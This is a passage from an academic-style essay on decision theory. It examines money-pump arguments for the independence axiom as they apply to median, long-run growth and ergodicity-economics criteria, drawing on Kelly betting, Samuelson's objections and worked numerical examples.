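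The same disagreement arose over Kendiukhov's *On The Independence Axiom*, which originally claimed that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps because they never make a plan they will later deviate from. Elliott Thornley objected in a comment that, on the usual definition of a money pump, sophisticated choosers who violate independence sometimes fall victim to one. Kendiukhov agreed and added a note saying that sophisticated choice is exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not. In his reply to Thornley, he kept the narrower claim that sophisticated choice prevents exploitation through a sequence of trades that the agent accepts one by one.

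The narrower claim is true of the median-growth agent, who refuses the exchanges that cost the naive agent 2 per cent. But she then pays 10 per cent to the other broker. A definition that counts only the smaller loss describes the trader's method better than the agent's position. Gustafsson reports Etchart's suggestion that competition among exploiters would lower their prices. In this tree, rival brokers might well undercut one another until the fee was close to zero. Gustafsson replies that the victims would still lose money, and that any payment for something available for free is enough for the argument.

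Some violations of independence need a different money pump. In the Allais paradox, the agent takes the certain 100 million francs in the first choice and the gamble for 500 million in the second. These preferences don't determine which option she would prefer if the urn held only balls 1 to 11. Gustafsson uses a fair coin to decide which of the two less attractive lotteries the agent holds. After the toss, she will pay to exchange that lottery for the one she prefers.

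Before the toss, she has a 5 per cent chance of 500 million, a 50 per cent chance of 100 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing, whether she makes both exchanges or neither. She foresees that she would pay for the exchanges, so she accepts an offer to pay a smaller fee now and keep what she has. Gustafsson's earlier case, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, was not a money pump in this strict sense, because the agent did not end up worse off in every state of the world than if she had refused all offers.

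An agent who maximises the median can escape the pump when her violation is the milder kind, in which a strict preference turns into indifference. If the chance of reaching the node is 0.4 instead of 0.6, both plans have a median of 1, and she will not pay at the start to be sure of either. Gustafsson extends the argument to such cases by assuming that making one possible prize worse always makes a lottery worse. The median does not satisfy this assumption, because taking 10 per cent off whatever she receives at the node leaves the median of either plan at 1. She escapes this pump only because, at the start, she does not mind losing money on a branch she has a 40 per cent chance of reaching.

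### Foresight and expected utility

An agent who foresees her own choices might seem to have become an expected-utility maximiser, since she no longer makes plans that she will abandon. Her choices among single lotteries show that she hasn't. Offer her A or B with no tree around them, and she takes B, as the medians are 2 and 3. If a utility function u described her, this would mean that

0.6 u(3) + 0.4 u(1) > u(2).

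Now offer her the two plans as single lotteries, with no later choice to make. She takes the plan for A, which would mean that

0.6 u(2) + 0.4 u(1) > 0.36 u(3) + 0.64 u(1).

Subtracting 0.4 u(1) from both sides and dividing by 0.6 gives u(2) > 0.6 u(3) + 0.4 u(1), which contradicts the first inequality. Foresight has changed her choices in decision trees but not her ranking of lotteries.

Her behaviour in trees also differs from an expected-utility maximiser's. She gets the plan for A if she must choose between A and B before chance moves, and the plan for B if she chooses afterwards. The same two lotteries are feasible in both cases, so she violates Hammond's axiom that only the feasible lotteries matter, though she satisfies the axiom that she should act at a node as if the tree began there. For the same reason, she would pay to have option B removed and would rather choose without learning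 the result of the chance move. An expected-utility maximiser who can take her time never has reason to pay for fewer options or refuse free information, provided neither affects the outcomes.

### What a sophisticated agent has to predict

A sophisticated agent can easily predict what she will do at a later node when one option there is clearly better by her own standards. Her choice is harder to predict when the options are tied, and if she violates independence, such ties can make a large difference to her earlier choices.

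Suppose the node has a third option, D, which triples her wealth with probability 0.9 and halves it with probability 0.1. At the node, B and D both have a median of 3, so she is indifferent between them. At the start, however, the plan to choose B has a median of 1, while the plan to choose D has a median of 3 because it triples her wealth with an overall probability of 0.54. A broker now offers to bind her to D for 10 per cent of her wealth, which would give her a median of 2.7. She should accept if she expects to choose B and refuse if she expects to choose D anyway, but she cannot predict her choice from her preferences at the node. An expected-utility maximiser does not have this problem, because two options that are equally good at the node contribute equally to the value of any plan.

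The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld used sequential choices in 1988 to argue that giving up independence is worse than giving up the requirement that an agent be able to rank all her options. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), Katie Steele says his argument depends mainly on how we model the agent's future choices between branches when she is indifferent between them. She thinks the argument, read this way, is much more persuasive than other commentators have made it seem, though she also considers how one might resist it.

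One proposal is that the agent sticks to her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. *Money-Pump Arguments* traces this rule to Rabinowicz, who stressed that it is rational for an agent to expect to follow it. The rule would break the tie in favour of D, but Gustafsson replies that if the agent is indifferent at the node, it is hard to see why choosing B there would be irrational. The rule also would not help her in the original tree, where she strictly prefers B to A.

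In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), Rabinowicz made the bolder proposal that an agent can combine foresight with resoluteness by predicting that her preferences will adjust to the plan she adopts. McClennen and others had treated the two as rival policies. Rabinowicz calls the combination "wise choice". If the median-growth agent expects that adopting the plan for A will make her prefer A at the node, she can refuse the broker and still get A. Foresight alone therefore does not commit her to paying the 10 per cent. She pays because she also expects to rank the options at the node without regard to her plan or to what might have happened, as separability requires. Wise choice gives up separability, so it needs the same defence as resolute choice.

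### How much sequential arguments can establish

Hammond's theorem gives a sophisticated agent little reason to change. One of its axioms requires that the shape of a tree not affect which lottery she ends up with, and she already knows that it does in her case. Steele criticises Hammond's argument and replaces it with one in the style of a Dutch book spread over time, which she thinks better achieves his aims. The agent herself has reason to avoid a sure loss. However, Steele notes that some philosophers deny that such losses matter, and for them the question about ties remains.

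Johanna Thoma has questioned whether the charge of exploitation can be stated consistently. As *Money-Pump Arguments* presents her objection, the charge relies on two standards of success. We predict that the agent will choose B at the node by assuming that she always aims for the best option then open to her, but we blame her for paying by comparing the result with the lotteries open to her at the start. Each standard is plausible, but neither supports both the prediction and the blame. Gustafsson answers that we can adopt both standards, because they never conflict for an agent who maximises expected utility. If the median-growth agent must violate one of them at the node, that is the argument's intended conclusion.

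This answer will convince those who already accept both standards, but an agent whose only standard is to do the best she can with what is now open to her has no reason to accept it. At the start she chooses a median of 1.8 over a median of 1 because it is larger, and at the node she would have chosen B for the same reason. To persuade her that she has made a mistake, one must first persuade her that her loss can fairly be measured against a plan she knows she will not carry out.

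## Criteria that rank plans by long-run growth rate

An agent who maximises growth may maximise either the expected growth rate over a fixed number of rounds or the growth rate her wealth would approach if play never stopped. These two criteria behave very differently in a decision tree, but they are easy to confuse because they can give the same number. For example, both rates are −0.053 a flip for the coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6.

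### Expected log growth over a fixed horizon

Let W₀ be the agent's starting wealth and W_T her wealth after T rounds. Since changes in log wealth add up from round to round,

E[ln W_T] = ln W₀ + E[change in round 1] + … + E[change in round T].

Suppose she has reached a node partway through. The changes so far are the same whatever she does next, so she compares only the expected changes still to come. If another continuation from this node had a higher expected log than the planned one, putting it into the plan at the start would have raised the plan's value by that difference times the probability of reaching the node. A plan that was best at the start is therefore still best at every node she can reach.

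The tree on which the median failed gives a numerical example of this. As before, she has a 60 per cent chance of reaching a node where A doubles her wealth for certain and B triples it with probability 0.6.

| Expected log of final wealth | Choosing A | Choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.416 | 0.396 |
| At the node | 0.693 | 0.659 |

She prefers A both times. She has no reason to pay a broker to bind her to A, because she predicts that she will choose A anyway.

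The rule is also easy to follow when her stakes do not affect the odds she will face later, because she can maximise the expected log change in the current round and ignore how many rounds remain. Kelly's gambler, for example, stakes a fifth of his money whether he has ten bets left or ten thousand. If a choice now affects later opportunities, for example by locking up her money for five years, she has to work backwards from the last round, but her later choices still agree with her plan.

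All this is ordinary expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. Dividing by the number of rounds, T, to get a rate per round doesn't change the ranking of plans, as long as T is the same for every plan.

### What the limit leaves out

The long-run growth rate is the limit of the total change in log wealth divided by the number of rounds. Any single loss short of ruin therefore has no effect on it, and neither does an endless series of losses if they become rare enough.

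Suppose an agent's log wealth would otherwise grow by 0.01 a round, and she gives up half of what she has at rounds 1, 2, 4 and so on up to round 1,024. That makes eleven halvings, which leave her with 1/2,048 of what she would have had. By round 1,024 an initial $1 would have become about $28,000, and she has $13.67. Yet her growth rate over those rounds has fallen by only 11 ln 2/1,024, or about 0.0074. If the halvings stop there, the reduction shrinks towards zero as she plays on. It does so even if she goes on halving her wealth at every power of two for ever:

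| Rounds played | Halvings | Share of wealth kept | Reduction in growth rate per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 1/32 | 0.217 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 1/2,048 | 0.0074 |
| 1,048,576 | 21 | 1/2,097,152 | 0.000014 |
| Limit | no end | approaches 0 | 0 |

Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, point out the same gap in a related long-run measure. Two investments tie in the limit if their wealth always differs by a constant factor, even though an investor strictly prefers one of them at every finite horizon.

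### Exploitation through indifference

A trader could ask the agent for these halvings, and her criterion would give her no reason to agree or to refuse. If she agrees, whether he has exploited her depends on why she wants a high growth rate, because Gustafsson's definition of exploitation requires an outcome that is worse in some respect the agent cares about. If she cares only about the limiting rate, she has lost nothing. If she cares about wealth and uses the rate to measure it, she is poorer at every date from the first round onwards, however the chance events turn out. Most people who recommend growth as a goal are surely in the second position, since a limiting rate is not something they can spend. In that case the measure is at fault, because it leaves out something she wants.

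She can also lose by her own measure. Suppose the trader asks for half her wealth in every round. Any finite number of payments leaves her limiting growth rate unchanged, but paying every time lowers it by ln 2, or about 0.69 per round. She can end up paying every time without ever choosing a plan that her criterion ranks below another. In each round, the plan to pay now and refuse in all later rounds has as high a limiting rate as any available plan, so she can adopt it and pay. In the next round, the plan to pay once more and then refuse is again among the best, so she can pay again.

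The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne describe a similar predicament called Satan's Apple. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take any number of them. She suffers no penalty for taking finitely many, but she is expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Taking any one piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, yet taking them all is a disaster. In both cases, no single choice affects the infinite total. But Eve strictly prefers to take each piece, whereas the growth maximiser is indifferent to each payment, so a tie-breaking rule might protect the growth maximiser.

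One candidate is the rule that an agent sticks to her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. If she planned to pay once and then refuse, she refuses in the next round. The rule stops her from postponing her refusal, but she can still pay once, or adopt a plan to pay at rounds 1, 2, 4 and so on.

She might instead break ties in favour of having more wealth after the next round. She would then refuse every halving, but the rule fails in other cases. Suppose her $100 earns nothing, and a fund that grows by 5 per cent a round charges 10 per cent to join. If she joins now, she will have $94.50 after the next round, and if she waits, she will have $100. Joining now and joining a round later have the same limiting rate, so under the tie-breaker she waits. The same reasoning applies in every later round, so she never joins. Like Eve, she strictly prefers at each step the choice that leaves her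 much worse off if she always makes it.

An overtaking rule does better. It ranks one plan above another if the first always has more wealth from some round onwards. Under this rule she refuses the halvings and joins the fund at once, because joining a round earlier leaves her 5 per cent richer at every date after she would otherwise have joined. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) quotes a version of the rule from Harry Markowitz, the founder of portfolio theory. If one portfolio has a higher expected log return than another, and returns are independent with the same distribution in every round, then with probability one the first eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Markowitz thought it fair to say that the first portfolio does better in the long run, though he added that an investor with a finite life need not choose it.

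The rule leaves some plans unranked. Suppose one plan bets all its wealth every round on a fair coin that multiplies it by 1.5 or divides it by 1.5, while the other keeps wealth constant. The expected change in log wealth is zero for both, and with probability one the lead keeps switching between them, so neither gets ahead for good. An alternative rule ranks one plan above another if its expected log wealth is higher from some round onwards. Under this rule, the two plans tie. The rule satisfies independence, because mixing a third plan into both multiplies the difference in their expected log wealth by the same probability at every round. It still can't rank two plans whose expected log wealth keeps crossing.

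It also violates continuity. Having $100 for ever ranks between having $90 for ever and having $90 that grows by 5 per cent a round, but no mixture of those two options is exactly as good as the $100. Any chance of the growing sum, however small, eventually makes the mixture better than the $100, and with no chance of it the mixture is worse.

Ziemba also describes David Luenberger's approach, which defines preferences over infinite sequences of wealth and ignores differences at finitely many dates. Under his assumptions, these preferences depend only on the mean and variance of the log return. The variance can distinguish plans with the same mean, but halving the agent's wealth once changes neither the mean nor the variance, so this approach does not protect the agent's money from the trader.

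### When the growth rate is itself uncertain

So far each plan has had one limiting rate, because chance events average out over many independent rounds. Suppose instead that a single toss of a fair coin permanently fixes an investment's growth rate at 5 per cent a round on heads or −2 per cent on tails. The alternative is a sure 1 per cent a round. If these rates are changes in log wealth, after 100 rounds the investment turns $100 into about $14,800 on heads or $13.50 on tails, and the alternative turns it into about $270.

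Maximising the limiting growth rate does not rank these two plans, because the investment has the higher rate after heads and the lower rate after tails, and playing longer never averages the two. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* explains growth optimality as a preference for more wealth over less where the passage of time reduces uncertainty, but here time does not reduce the uncertainty about the rate.

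The agent therefore needs a further way to weigh the two rates. If she averages them, the investment has a value of 1.5 per cent and she chooses it. Averaging makes her an expected-utility maximiser again, with each path's limiting rate as its utility. She could also count every point of decline three times. The investment would then score ½ × 5 − ½ × 6 = −0.5, and she would take the sure 1 per cent. This rule also satisfies independence, since it ranks plans by the expected value of a different score on paths. If she judged plans by their worst possible rate, she would also take the sure 1 per cent. But she would violate independence, because mixing a sufficiently bad third plan into any two others would make them tie.

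Defenders of growth as a criterion usually object to averages over possible outcomes because nobody experiences them. That objection applies to the 1.5 per cent average here, because the coin is tossed only once and no path grows at that rate. If the coin were tossed afresh each round, the growth rate of nearly every path would settle at 1.5 per cent, and the agent could defend the average as a description of what will happen to her.

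### Two ways of averaging over time

Averaging becomes harder when plans differ in how long they take. In *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries*, Berman and Kirstein (2021) studied lotteries in which a payment of known size arrives at an uncertain time. They assumed that gains add up, so the growth rate is the payment divided by the waiting time. Suppose $10 arrives after either one or two seconds, with equal probability. The growth rate is either $10 or $5 a second, and its expected value, which Berman and Kirstein call the ensemble average, is $7.50 a second. An agent who plays the lottery repeatedly collects $10 every 1.5 seconds on average, or $6.67 a second, which they call the time average.

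An agent who uses the ensemble average prefers this lottery to $10 after exactly 1.5 seconds, because the early payment raises the average rate by more than the late one lowers it. An agent who uses the time average is indifferent between the two options.

The main text of the paper presents both criteria as consistent with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Its appendix shows that the time average satisfies independence when every lottery pays the same amount, but can violate it when the amounts differ. The appendix gives an example with three lotteries:

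| Lottery | Payment | Average wait | Time average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 1.5 seconds | $6.67 a second |
| B | $8 | 0.95 seconds | $8.42 a second |
| C | $2 | 3.4 seconds | $0.59 a second |
| A with probability 0.1, otherwise C | $2.80 on average | 3.21 seconds | $0.87 a second |
| B with probability 0.1, otherwise C | $2.60 on average | 3.155 seconds | $0.82 a second |

The agent prefers B to A, but mixing in C reverses her preference. When she can play B repeatedly, she can use the time it saves to earn more than $8 a second. When she spends most of her time waiting for C, she can earn less than $1 a second with that time, so A's extra $2 is worth more than the time B saves.

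This reversal need not make her depart from a plan. Suppose the whole process repeats for ever, and in each round she has a 10 per cent chance of choosing between A and B and otherwise gets C. She plans to choose A, which earns her $0.87 a second overall. When the choice comes up, she can value her time at that rate. A is then worth 10 − 0.87 × 1.5, or about $8.69, and B is worth 8 − 0.87 × 0.95, or about $7.17, so she still chooses A. She would switch to B only if she compared the rates she would earn if A or B filled every future round, which are $6.67 and $8.42 a second. The axiom applies to comparisons between lotteries that each run for ever on their own, but when she chooses between A and B, C is still part of her future.

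Berman and Kirstein also reanalysed two experiments in which people chose between such lotteries. The further the ensemble average of the riskier lottery exceeded its time average, the more people chose the lottery with the safer date. This result counts against the ensemble average as a description of people's choices, but it does little to support the time average, which predicts indifference in these choices, as Berman and Kirstein acknowledge.

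### Ruin

Expected log growth is an expected utility only if wealth stays above zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of ending with nothing gives a plan an expected log of minus infinity. An agent who applies the formula literally is therefore indifferent between a one-in-a-billion chance of ending with nothing and a 99 per cent chance.

This breaks continuity, because no mixture of $200 and $0 is exactly as good as $100. It also breaks independence in the milder way, by turning a strict preference into indifference. She prefers $200 to $100, but if she adds the same small chance of $0 to each, both have a value of minus infinity. If every available plan carries some slight risk of total loss, as real plans probably do, she is indifferent between all of them.

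Kelly's rule avoids the problem in the game Kelly described. Ziemba notes that a gambler who follows it without borrowing never stakes everything on a bet he could lose, so he cannot go bankrupt if money is infinitely divisible. The problem arises when the gambler faces risks that he cannot remove by betting less.

Setting a floor just above zero restores the axioms but still leaves some strange results. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, imagine someone with $10,000 who faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A multiplies her wealth by 1/1,000 every round, so she is certain to end with a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise by 10 to the power −200,000, so she has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of ending with $10 million. In powers of ten, the expected growth rate is −3 a round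 for A and about −19 for B, so the growth criterion recommends A, which almost nobody would choose.

Every quantity here is finite, and maximising expected log wealth in this example violates none of the axioms. It goes wrong because the logarithm gives enormous weight to the difference between two worthless sums. A floor of one cent on final wealth would correct this, since both disasters would then count as one cent and B would win easily. But the goal of maximising growth doesn't determine where to put the floor.

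### Kelly, Samuelson and very unlikely events

Paul Samuelson spent decades attacking the use of Kelly's rule as general advice. Ziemba, who defends the rule, sets out four objections and accepts the mathematics behind all of them. First, maximising expected log wealth does not maximise the expected value of any essentially different utility function. Second, an investor who follows the rule may still lose a great deal, however long she invests. Third, she is not certain to end up ahead of an investor who follows another strategy. Fourth, the limit of an expected utility as the horizon grows is not itself an expected utility, as Samuelson and Robert Merton argued in 1974.

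A simulation by Ziemba and Donald Hausch shows the risk. A gambler starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, which return an average of $1.14 for every $1 staked. In 1,000 runs of Kelly's rule, the median result was $17,269, and 166 runs ended with more than $100,000. But 130 runs ended at or below $1,000, and the worst ended with $18. When the gambler staked half as much each time, the median fell to $8,043 and the worst result rose to $145.

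Kelly and Samuelson disagreed about how much weight to give to paths that almost never occur. Kelly relied on the law of large numbers, which makes the shares of good and bad rounds nearly predictable over a long horizon. Samuelson replied that an expected-utility maximiser may have to consider shares that occur very rarely, because so much is at stake if they do. Eden and colleagues (including Larry Samuelson, a different economist) have worked out which of these rare shares matter.

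They begin with utility functions of the form w^(1−η)/(1−η), where w is final wealth and η measures aversion to risk. An agent with η = 0 maximises expected wealth, and as η approaches 1 her choices approach those of someone with logarithmic utility. For each plan, they ask what steady growth rate she would find equally good. The results for the coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 are as follows.

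| Agent maximises the expected value of | Share of heads that decides the value | Equally good steady growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth (η = 0) | 71% | 0.049 |
| Log wealth (η approaches 1) | 50% | −0.053 |
| −1/wealth (η = 2) | 29% | −0.154 |

Paths with about 71 per cent heads account for most of the expected wealth. The chance of such a path shrinks by roughly 9 per cent with every flip, but wealth on it grows by about 15 per cent, so expected wealth grows by a factor of about 0.91 × 1.155, or 1.05, per flip. Paths with 50 per cent heads are typical, but wealth shrinks on them. Wealth grows faster on paths with 90 per cent heads, but these are too rare to contribute as much. For the agent with η = 2, unusually unlucky paths contribute most to expected utility, because −1/wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

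Eden and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern over long horizons. An agent with such a utility function chooses according to one unlikely share of good and bad rounds, except that an agent with logarithmic utility chooses according to the typical share. The others therefore invest as Kelly would have advised someone with distorted beliefs. For example, given the same tips as Kelly's gambler, an agent with η = 2 stakes about 10 per cent of her money, half what he does. Kelly would advise that stake if the tips were right 55 per cent of the time instead of 60.

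Over a long enough horizon, an agent with one of these utility functions would also not give up any fixed part of her growth rate, however small, for a perfect forecast of how many good and bad rounds lie ahead. A single share of good rounds dominates her expected utility, and she has already chosen the best action for that share.

Eden and colleagues also consider agents whose utility is unbounded in both directions, such as w − 1/w. In their example, a stock gains 10 per cent in 95 per cent of rounds and loses 80 per cent in the rest, while cash always loses 3 per cent. An investor who held only the stock would almost surely grow rich in the long run, but the agent with utility w − 1/w puts only about 87 per cent of her money in it. With any more, the vanishing chance of ruin would dominate her calculation, even though an observer would almost never see that ruin happen.

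Suppose one coin toss fixes an investment's growth rate for ever, at either 5 or −2 per cent. Over a long horizon, an agent with η below 1 values the investment as if it were sure to grow at 5 per cent, and an agent with η above 1 values it as if it were sure to grow at −2 per cent. Only an agent with logarithmic utility (η = 1) values it as if it were sure to grow at the average rate of 1.5 per cent.

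All of these agents maximise an expected utility of final wealth, so a money pump cannot settle the dispute between Kelly and Samuelson over which consistent attitude to risk an investor should have. Eden and colleagues do not take sides, but they think their results make it reasonable to ask whether maximising expected utility is rational at all over very long horizons. The growth maximiser can use this to answer critics who treat expected utility as the obvious standard, but it gives her no defence against the trader who asks for half her wealth.

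### Whether growth criteria need uncertainty to vanish

A recent exchange concerns how much risk a growth maximiser faces. *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Ford and Kay, 2023) argues that ergodicity economics is traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification, and that growth-optimal approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory. *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen, Connaughton and colleagues, 2023) takes the central charge to be that ergodicity economics works only where no measurable uncertainty is left, and so avoids the problem that a theory of risky choice should solve. It answers that uncertainty is large, on any reasonable measure, where its model operates. It also cites experiments in which the model's predictions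 differ from those of expected utility theory, a difference that depends on changing the evaluation function with the wealth dynamics. *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (Ford and Kay, 2024) maintains that the original criticism remains unanswered.

Over many coin flips, the average growth rate becomes more predictable while wealth becomes less so. For the coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, the standard deviation of the average growth rate falls from about 0.046 after 100 flips to 0.0046 after 10,000, and it tends to zero. The standard deviation of log wealth rises from 4.6 to 46 between the same two points. After 100 flips, a player one standard deviation above the mean of log wealth is already about 9,500 times as rich as a player one standard deviation below it.

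The charge therefore holds against an agent who ranks plans only by their limiting growth rates. When each plan has a single limiting rate, she compares two certain numbers and never has to weigh one risk against another. The charge fails against an agent who maximises expected log wealth over ten rounds, because she is uncertain about both her wealth and her growth rate. Her criterion is also a form of expected utility, contrary to Ford and Kay's claim of a general incompatibility. They are more convincing when they say that any general theory of decision under uncertainty needs psychology. Someone offered a permanent growth rate of either 5 or −2 per cent on the toss of a coin has to decide how much she minds the −2, and she cannot settle that by considering how long the result will last.

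## Criteria whose evaluation function changes with the wealth dynamics

An agent who maximises expected log wealth stays consistent because she applies the same function of wealth at every node. Under ergodicity economics, an agent changes the function when the wealth dynamics change, so she may accept a bet in one setting and refuse the same bet in another. Some defenders of the theory say that she therefore violates independence but that this does her no harm.

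### How the dynamics determine the function

The ergodicity transformation is an increasing function v of wealth whose changes from round to round are independent and have the same distribution, whatever the agent's wealth. By the law of large numbers, the average change in v per round converges over many rounds to the expected change in a single round.

This is why Peters and Gell-Mann pair additive dynamics with wealth itself and multiplicative dynamics with its logarithm. If every coin flip adds $50 or subtracts $40, the change in wealth has the same distribution each time. If every flip multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, a player with $100 wins $50 or loses $40 and a player with $1,000 wins $500 or loses $400, but the change in the logarithm of wealth has the same distribution for both.

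Other wealth dynamics require other evaluation functions. Suppose each flip raises the square root of wealth by 1 or lowers it by 0.5. Then v is the square root of wealth, as long as wealth stays well above zero. A player with $100 wins $21 or loses $9.75, while a player with $10,000 wins $201 or loses $99.75. The second player is a hundred times as rich, but her stakes are only about ten times as large, so these dynamics lie between the additive and the multiplicative.

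For wealth that moves continuously, *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* gives a general test. Suppose that when wealth is x, it drifts at an average rate a(x) and has random fluctuations of size b(x). The agent needs a function v that drifts at a constant rate α and fluctuates by a constant amount β. Itô's lemma, the rule for how a function of a randomly moving quantity changes, turns this into two equations:

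b(x) v′(x) = β

a(x) v′(x) + ½ b(x)² v″(x) = α.

The first equation gives v′(x) = β/b(x). In other words, v must be flatter where wealth fluctuates more, so that the fluctuations in v have the same size everywhere. Substituting this into the second equation leaves a condition on the drift:

a(x) = b(x) (α/β + b′(x)/2).

The transformation v exists only if the condition holds, in which case it is the integral of β/b(x), up to the choice of zero point and unit. It is linear when b is constant and logarithmic when b is proportional to wealth. In the logarithmic case, the drift must also be proportional to wealth.

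The derivation also works in reverse, since almost any smooth, increasing utility function is the ergodicity transformation for some dynamics. An exponential function, which makes an agent seek risk, fits a process in which fluctuations shrink as wealth grows, so that anyone who gets rich tends to stay rich. An analyst who could choose the dynamics could therefore justify almost any attitude to risk. We can derive definite advice from the theory only if we can establish the dynamics without looking at the agent's choices.

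### Expected utility within one process

If all the plans open to an agent share the same transformation v, ranking them by long-run growth is the same as ranking them by the expected value of v at any fixed date, because the average growth of v over time equals its expected change per round. This is expected utility with v as the utility function, so it satisfies independence. Changes in v add up from round to round, so the argument that expected log growth is consistent at every node also applies to v.

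*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* presents this equivalence as its central result, but acknowledges that the same person will value the same gamble differently if the mode of repetition changes. If she has $100, taking the bet of +$50 or −$40 is worth as much to her as having $105 if gains add up, but only $94.87 if they compound, because 94.87 is the geometric mean of 150 and 60. She therefore accepts the bet when gains add up and refuses it when they compound. The paper says an expected-utility theorist would call this a preference reversal.

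An agent with a single utility function can bet differently when the wealth dynamics change, because the same bet then leads to different final outcomes. Suppose a traveller has $100, needs $110 for a ticket and cares about nothing else. She can either take two rounds of a bet on a fair coin or accept a friend's offer that gives her an even chance of the ticket. If gains are additive, each round wins $50 or loses $40, so she ends with $200, $110 or $20 and can buy the ticket with probability 3/4. If they compound, each round raises her wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%, so she ends with $225, $90 or $36 and the probability is only 1/4. She therefore takes the bet in the first case and the friend's offer in the second, with the same utility function in both. Doctor and colleagues point out more generally that expected utility applies to the final wealth a whole process produces, not to each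 round as if its result were final.

The commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* who likened the growth maximiser to a log maximiser extends the comparison to additive dynamics by noting that the logarithm is nearly a straight line when a bet is small relative to wealth. At $10,000, a log maximiser would value the bet of +50 or −40 at $4.90, almost the same as its average gain of $5. But the two agents differ at $100. A log maximiser considering a single round accepts the bet only if (W + 50)(W − 40) exceeds W², which requires more than $200, while the agent who uses linear utility under additive dynamics accepts it at any wealth. The commenter replies that the linear agent is wrong to accept, because large additive bets expose her to ruin. That may be a good objection to her attitude to risk, but linear utility satisfies independence just as the logarithm does.

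### A shared component that changes the dynamics

To show that independence fails, one must hold the choice between A and B fixed and change only what the agent would get if the choice never arose. Kendiukhov offers such a case in a comment on his essay. One compound lottery combines A with a component C, and the other combines B with the same C. He argues that if C is a multiplicative process, the dynamics as a whole are multiplicative, so the agent uses logarithmic utility and may prefer A to B. If C is additive, she uses linear utility and may prefer B to A.

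Suppose an agent has $100 and faces a fair coin toss. If it lands heads, she chooses between keeping her money (A) and taking the bet of +$50 or −$40 in every round, with gains and losses that add up (B). She can borrow if her wealth falls below zero. If it lands tails, she gets C, which is either a job with a fixed wage or a fund whose returns compound. On Kendiukhov's account, she plans to choose B on heads if C is the job, and A if C is the fund. This would clearly violate independence.

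But it is doubtful that the theory recommends this. When C is the fund, her wealth follows additive dynamics after heads and multiplicative dynamics after tails, and no single function of wealth has the same distribution of changes in both. Calling the whole lottery multiplicative is therefore a further decision. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* also requires the long-run growth rate to be the same on practically every path, and expressly excludes processes that split into parts with different rates, as this one does at the coin toss.

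Now suppose the coin has landed heads, so the fund is no longer possible. If the agent uses the function that fits the process she is now in, she takes the bet, as she would have if tails had meant the job. Her preference at the node is then separable. If she also plans for heads this way from the start, C does not affect her plan.

She could instead keep using the logarithm because the coin might have given her the fund. She then refuses the bet, and C does affect her choice. A second commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* had asked for an example like this, in which a fresh evaluation at a node favours departing from the plan but the agent follows it anyway. Kendiukhov calls such an agent resolute. But refusing costs her an average of $5 a round on the only path she will live through. If a theory rejects averages over lives she will not live, it would be odd for her bets to depend on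 a fund she never received.

In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) recommend the separable approach for software agents that learn by trial and reward. They describe a delivery robot that can take a slow, safe route or a quick route through a crowd, with a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed on each trip. Its owner may deploy it in a small town or a big city, and the risk and the best policy differ between the two. A policy that does best on average over both places may do poorly in each. They conclude that the robot should learn what works best over time in the place where it actually is.

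The theory also departs from independence in a milder way. In its most basic form, it prefers one process to another if the probability that the first yields more wealth approaches one over time. Suppose we add a fair coin toss that replaces either process with the same process C on tails. The better process can then be ahead only on heads, so its probability of being ahead never exceeds one half, and the criterion no longer ranks the two, whatever C is. The agent can restore the preference by comparing the processes separately on heads and on tails, which is how an agent with separable preferences would plan.

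### A pump that uses a change of dynamics

Even if C has no effect, an agent whose evaluation function changes over time may lose money. Suppose she has $100 under additive dynamics, and a trader charges her $4 for the bet of +$50 or −$40. Before the coin is tossed, the dynamics become multiplicative, and the trader offers to cancel the bet for another $4.

| Stage | Function | If she refuses the trader | If she accepts | Choice |
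|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains add up | Wealth | $100 | $146 or $56, mean $101 | Buys the bet |
| Gains compound | Logarithm of wealth | $146 or $56, geometric mean $90.42 | $92 | Cancels the bet |

She ends with $92 and no bet, though she could have kept her $100 by refusing both offers. This counts as a money pump only if she knew the change was coming, in which case she chose naively.

A sophisticated chooser would refuse to buy, because she would foresee the cancellation and compare $92 with $100. But the trader can adapt the pump to her. Suppose she already holds the bet, and he plans to offer to take it from her without payment once gains compound. She foresees that she will agree, because she will then prefer $100 to a bet with a geometric mean of $94.87. She currently values the bet at $105, so he offers to drop his plan for $4. If she pays, she keeps the bet and ends up with $146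 or $56, a mean of $101. If she refuses, she will give up the bet and have $100. She therefore pays, although she could have kept the bet for free by declining his later offer.

Neither version of the pump needs a chance event before the choice. In each period the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single function, so her preferences in that period satisfy independence, but she is dynamically inconsistent because the function changes between periods. Someone with linear utility on weekdays and logarithmic utility at weekends would have the same problem. The pump therefore shows that an agent who always uses the function for the current dynamics can be exploited, but not that ergodicity economics violates independence.

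### When the agent foresees the change

A defender can reply that an agent who foresees the change faces a single process, with an additive stage followed by a multiplicative one, and should have evaluated it as a whole instead of treating the first stage as a separate additive process.

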